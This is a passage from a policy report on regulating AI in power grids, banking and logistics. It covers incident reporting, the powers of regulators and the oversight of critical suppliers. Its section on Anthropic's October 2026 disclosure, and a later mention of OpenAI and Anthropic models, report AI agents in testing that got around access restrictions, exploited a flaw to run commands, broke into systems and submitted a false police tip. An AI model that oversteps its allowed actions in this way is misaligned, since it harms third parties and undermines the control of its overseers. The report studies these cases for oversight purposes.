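1,000 × 60% × 50% × 5% = 15

Perhaps few of those 15 reports would mention AI. The percentages are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower, but nobody has the data to correct them. A low count of publicly reported AI failures is therefore weak evidence that these systems are safe.

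### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

Developers sometimes disclose failures that operators would not have found. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal. It had briefed the White House on the cases involving government sites and notified each agency.

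In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

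Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police told the Associated Press they learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on Wednesday, 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

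Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. Reporting deadlines normally start when a company becomes aware of a problem, so a deadline would have affected only the nine days, and Article 73's general 15-day limit would have allowed that delay. A faster report would have required better monitoring. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

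The affected organisations can't be relied on to notice either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organisations affected in earlier incidents had not detected the intrusion. A utility has more reason than a website owner to watch its systems closely, but it may have just as much trouble recognising that an AI agent caused an odd command.

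Anthropic also withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, other operators can't tell which kind of system was vulnerable, though they can learn that Claude sometimes works around a restriction instead of stopping, which is worth testing for before they connect it to anything important. Developer reports like this one cover only what the developer can see and chooses to publish, so they would rarely include failures of a fraud model that a bank runs on its own computers.

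### Whether a new duty would help

Companies have good reasons to oppose another report. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single cyber incident at a US utility can already require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. Many commenters on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other rules, according to Mascellino. The national cyber director responded in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). A separate AI report would also be due while engineers were busy restoring the service.

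Confidentiality is also a problem, because a report that explains exactly which conditions cause a grid tool to make errors would be very useful to an attacker. And if naming AI as the cause could lead to an inspection or a lawsuit, staff have a reason to call the event a software fault or operator error. A badly designed reporting duty could therefore make the reports regulators receive less honest than they are now.

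A cheaper option is to add one field to the forms that companies already submit. Companies would state whether software that predicts, recommends or decides contributed to the event and, if so, which product and version. This wording would avoid most arguments about the definition of AI. Companies could answer "not yet known" at first and complete the field in their final report, because they may not know the cause in the first 24 hours. The report would go to the same people under the same confidentiality rules.

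Agencies change their reporting forms fairly often. In November 2026, CISA added more detailed questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats to its form. Changing the DORA form would be slower because an EU regulation prescribes it. It is also possible to send one report to many authorities. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a platform that does this for manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act.

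The product name may be the most valuable part of the answer. If three grid companies each named the same tool after an outage, an authority could notice a link that no company could see alone.

One field on the reporting form would probably be enough to capture the courier's failure, the forecast error that led to power cuts, and the fraud incident if the bank reported it. It wouldn't capture the forecast error that reserves covered, because the operator wouldn't be filling in a form. Requiring operators to report such errors would take an accuracy threshold that suited very different grids.

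A confidential near-miss scheme would suit these cases better. American aviation has had one since 1976. NASA collects the reports and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish the people who sent them, except for accidents and crimes. NERC already publishes anonymous lessons from grid events, so it could include mistakes by AI tools without creating a new institution. But participation would be voluntary, and the companies that monitor their models least would notice the fewest near misses to report.

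## Who can inspect, correct or stop the system

A failure report is of little use unless its recipient can act on it. Under the AI Act, an authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after a provider reports a serious incident, according to *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act. For most infrastructure AI, though, any report goes to a regulator whose powers come from energy, financial or transport law, and those powers may not extend to the company that built the model.

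### A map of powers

The table shows what each authority can do about an AI system already in use. A "yes" under the last two headings usually means the authority can act only if it finds a breach of the rules it enforces.

| Authority | Demand documents | Test the model | Reach the vendor | Order a change | Order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act market surveillance authority, for high-risk AI | Yes, including training data | Yes, with source code as a last resort | Yes | Yes | Yes, by restriction or recall |
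| EU AI Office, for AI systems | Yes | Yes | Only developers that built both the model and the system | Yes | Yes |
| NIS2 authority | Yes | Security scans and audits | Only if NIS2 covers the vendor too | Yes, on security | As a last resort, by suspending an authorisation |
| FERC and NERC | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only to end a breach |
| Ofgem | Yes | Security tests | Not under current law | Yes | Only to end a breach |
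| EU financial supervisors | Yes | By inspecting the bank | Through the bank's contract, or EU overseers for critical providers | Yes | Yes, by making the bank suspend the service |
| EU vehicle and machinery authorities | Yes | Yes, as part of the product | Yes | Yes | Yes, by recall |
| NHTSA and FMCSA | Yes | Yes, in the vehicle | Yes | Yes, by recall | Yes, if a trucking company is an imminent hazard |

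Authorities that regulate operators, unlike those that regulate products, mostly can't go straight to the manufacturer. The power grid is the clearest example. If a NERC auditor suspects that a transmission operator's AI tool sometimes recommends opening the wrong breaker, the auditor can demand the operator's records, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. But the vendor doesn't have to hand over its test results, because NERC's standards bind only the companies that own, operate or use the grid.

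In an emergency, the reliability coordinator, a control centre that oversees several operators' grids, can intervene fastest. It can instruct the transmission operator to open or close a line, and the operator must generally obey. The instruction covers only the line, so the operator decides whether to turn the AI off. If the operator forgets to do so, the AI could reverse the change a minute later.

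In warehouses, how quickly an inspector can stop a dangerous robot depends on the country. A British safety inspector who sees a robot about to injure someone can issue a prohibition notice that stops the work immediately. An OSHA inspector in the US has to ask a federal court for an order if the employer won't stop voluntarily.

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The state could stop the software by suspending the permits because Cruise both built and operated the system. A grid company's licence doesn't give a regulator that power over the company's software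 vendor.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to vendors that energy regulators lack. *Article 74*, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI to give these authorities full access to their documentation and their training and testing data. An authority can also see the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found other tests and documents insufficient.

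If the AI endangers people and breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 79* gives the company at most 15 working days to comply. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict the system or ban it from the national market, and other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. However, the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to infrastructure AI until December 2027.

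Withdrawing a product could also disrupt the electricity supply if, for example, 30 grid companies rely on the same switching tool. A sensible authority would first ask the energy regulator which companies could manage without it, and Article 74 requires governments to help the two kinds of authority coordinate.

A bank's financial supervisor is also its AI Act authority for high-risk AI directly connected with its financial services, unless the government appoints someone else. This arrangement matters less for payments than for lending, because ordinary fraud scoring isn't high-risk.

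The July 2026 amendment gave the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive power over AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on. These powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Office can enter a provider's business premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order access to the AI. It can also charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

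The exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive power cover most of the AI that concerns infrastructure operators. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment, excludes AI safety components in critical infrastructure, AI in products such as vehicles and machinery, and AI that financial institutions provide under the oversight of their own supervisors. So if OpenAI sold a grid company a high-risk switching tool built on OpenAI's own model, a national authority would supervise the tool. If the company bought OpenAI's assistant to summarise alarms, and the assistant wasn't high-risk, the AI Office would be responsible for it but would have almost no safety duties to enforce.

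### When a vendor says its system isn't high-risk

Under Article 80 of the Act, an authority must evaluate a system if it has good reason to think the provider wrongly used the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to comply with the Act. The provider must then correct every copy it has sold in the EU, so one authority's finding can affect customers in 27 countries.

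Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a provider faces fines if it misses the authority's deadline or misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time may avoid a fine. This seems fair because classification is hard, but it gives providers little reason to choose the stricter classification when in doubt.

The text of Article 80 refers only to systems that a provider has exempted under the filter. A vendor that decides its tool isn't a safety component never uses the filter. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude demand forecasts, imbalance forecasts and outage warnings from being safety components, because they have no direct safety function. On a literal reading, an authority couldn't use Article 80 against any of these tools. But the article's title covers any system that a provider has classified as non-high-risk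 "in application of Annex III", so an authority could argue that the procedure applies to them too.

An authority that overcame this obstacle would still have to evaluate the system using the Commission's guidelines, as Article 80 requires. Those guidelines don't bind a court, but the authority would find it awkward to rely on them against a vendor that had followed them.

Authorities also have to find these systems. The EU database, which the European Commission also encourages buyers to check, lists only systems exempted under the filter. To find the others, an authority would probably have to rely on a complaint, perhaps from a rival vendor or an engineer at the grid company.

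If the tool really isn't high-risk, its sector supervisor is normally the only authority that can step in. An AI Act authority can still evaluate any AI system that endangers people, but it checks for compliance with the Act, which imposes few requirements on a load forecast. General EU product law might let the authority act against a dangerous product even if it complies with the Act, though this would be untested for grid software. An energy regulator could ask the grid company about the forecast, and a financial supervisor could ask a bank about its fraud model. A haulier's routing software may have no supervisor unless it affects drivers' hours or their personal data.

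### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Of the three industries, only finance has regulators that directly oversee important technology suppliers. In Britain, the idea came from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (quoted in HM Treasury, 2024).

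The EU designated its first critical technology providers under DORA on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the supervisors started from registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies. They include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM, SAP, several telecoms and consulting firms, and Fidelity National Information Services, which sells payment and banking software.

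The EU's list of critical third-party providers under DORA includes no stand-alone AI developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. The oversight may still reach their models indirectly, because banks can buy access to many AI models through the cloud companies on the list. Officials at a discussion of DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) reports the same expectation.

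Designated companies can face audits, incident-reporting demands and possibly on-site inspections, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. DORA lets the overseers fine a company that refuses to provide information, but they can only recommend changes to its services. The company has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If the risk remains, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend the service or end their contracts, though this threat is hard to believe when a bank runs everything on one cloud.

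The oversight teams are also small. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts their staff at about 30, fewer than two per company, although joint examination teams can draw on national supervisors. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers, even when an EU subsidiary is on the list.

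Britain's regime is narrower but gives its regulators more direct powers. The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, published by Compare the Cloud, lists scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts among the requirements. The regulators can also order a designated company to change what it does or stop supplying financial firms, but they can't fine it.

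Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. With a few weeks left, the Treasury has designated the major cloud providers, but none of the four companies on its list is a stand-alone AI developer.

Both regimes focus on resilience, and the FCA says its oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. A bank that uses a cloud company's fraud model is still responsible for checking the model's accuracy.

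### Why energy and logistics have no equivalent

Energy regulators couldn't easily copy DORA because they don't know which suppliers the industry depends on. DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, so the authorities can see when many banks use the same company. Grid companies must manage supplier risk under NIS2 and CIP-013, but neither requires them to keep comparable registers that regulators could combine.

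Grid companies traditionally bought control software and ran it on their own computers, so a vendor's bankruptcy or technical failure didn't immediately affect the grid. Cloud-based AI removes some of that protection. Logistics also has a regulatory gap, because ships, ports, trucks and warehouses have different regulators, and none has a clear reason to oversee a supplier to all of them.

NIS2 covers cloud providers directly, generally under the authority of the country where they have their main EU establishment. For a company run from Dublin, that is Ireland, one of the four countries the Commission took to court in July for not implementing the directive. A Polish grid company's security could therefore depend on an Irish authority with no particular reason to consider Poland's electricity supply.

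Britain may get closer to an equivalent for energy through its cyber bill, which would let regulators designate critical suppliers, although the bill is mainly about security.

### Many operators, one model

A shared supplier can make failures happen together even if it doesn't make them more common. Suppose 20 neighbouring grid operators each have a 1% chance of a very bad demand forecast on any given evening, which is three or four evenings a year. If they use separate models that fail independently, at least five of them will have a bad forecast on the same evening about once every 2,000 years. If they share one model that fails everywhere in the same unusual weather, all 20 will have a bad forecast on the same three or four evenings each year.

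Real forecasts are somewhere in between, because separate models often learn from similar weather data. The difference matters a great deal for a power grid, because operators who run short rely on help from their neighbours, who can't provide it if they made the same mistake.

A bank can also have this problem without knowing it. It might buy fraud scoring from one company and transaction screening from another, and find out during an outage that both run on the same cloud. The OMFIF advisers argue that conventional reports to overseers can hide such concentrations, because each report describes one operator.

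The available figures, which don't separate AI from other technology, show that supplier failures are common in finance. Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) attributes about a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report to third parties. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* gives a lower share, about one in five, for cyber incidents at euro-area banks. It adds that malicious actions made up a relatively small share of major incidents, which supports treating a supplier's ordinary mistakes as seriously as attacks on it.

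Designating the largest suppliers leaves out other companies whose failures can cause wide disruption. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, points to disruptive incidents at companies that aren't on the EU's DORA list. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company on neither the EU nor the British list, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks, airlines and ports on the same day. A bad update to a widely used AI model could spread in much the same way, although the CrowdStrike failure didn't come from an AI model's mistake.

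### Oversight of AI developers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model, require changes, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first test concerns the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission itself has said only that it is assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, so it isn't clear that the rules cover these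 tests, and lawyers disagree about this in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House's voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they know which standards to check against. The accord doesn't cover the power companies, banks and hauliers that use the models.

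Oversight of developers can find problems that no operator could, such as a model's tendency to work around restrictions. It could also improve every product built on the model. But the Commission or an auditor would learn almost nothing from it about how a particular company has set up its tool, such as whether a control-room assistant can send commands.

An order against a developer could disrupt operators by cutting off the control-room assistants built on its model. The Commission would be examining the model, and the energy regulator might not know which companies used it.

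### Sector supervisors or AI specialists

The way these systems fail is a strong argument for leaving infrastructure AI to sector supervisors. The danger of a wrong forecast depends on the operator's reserves, and the danger of a switching tool depends on its backup. An AI specialist could examine the outage tool thoroughly and still miss that the company had retired the independent system that protected its lines, because that system wasn't AI. An energy regulator is more likely to ask about the protection system.

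Sector supervisors already enforce licences and can impose penalties, and they deal with the same companies every year. A second regulator could give a company conflicting instructions about the same software. The EU accepted much of this argument when it moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime to avoid duplicate requirements, and Britain bases its whole approach on it.

One argument for AI-specific supervision is that most sector supervisors can't demand a vendor's test data, and many couldn't interpret it if they had it. They also see only their own industry. If the same vision model failed to detect a person beside a port crane, a warehouse robot and a substation fence, three authorities might each investigate one accident without connecting it to the others. Sector rules may also direct supervisors' attention away from such failures, as with NERC's focus on attackers.

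Official reviews mostly support the critics on expertise. In December 2024, the GAO found that none of the federal agencies' first assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure fully measured both how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the £10 million the government had promised for British regulators' AI skills was clearly insufficient. The Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities in January 2026 for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI.

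Even financial regulators can have trouble getting access to vendors. The US credit union regulator lacks bank regulators' power to examine outside technology companies, and the GAO has repeatedly asked Congress to grant it that power. In payments, the OMFIF advisers think many authorities could buy advanced analytical tools, but far fewer have the staff, data and procedures to use them well.

Regulators seem to recognise the problem. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities named external dependencies and emerging technologies among the financial system's main vulnerabilities (European Banking Authority, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit*, 2026). They have also started asking critical providers how they handle AI-driven cyber threats (Linklaters, 2026). This suggests willingness more than ability, since the authorities are still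 gathering information and have imposed no new obligations. Their questions also concern attacks, which supervisors already understood better than model errors.

AI-specific authorities haven't shown that they would do better. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because some member states hadn't set up their authorities. The 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but makes this subject to the normal budget process. Even with strong legal powers, an authority with only a few engineers would struggle to examine one large vendor.

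A more promising arrangement is to leave decisions with the sector supervisor and give it access to vendors and to a shared group of AI experts. DORA's joint teams are an early version of this for cloud companies. Germany has chosen the Bundesnetzagentur, its electricity network regulator, as its main AI Act authority, which could combine knowledge of electricity networks and of AI in one agency if its departments talk to each other. A shared group would also be well placed to notice the three accidents involving the vision model.

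Leaving AI to the sector supervisor wouldn't be enough for much of logistics, which has no such supervisor. No regulator is responsible for checking whether a haulier's dispatch model works, or what the haulier would do if the model stopped working.
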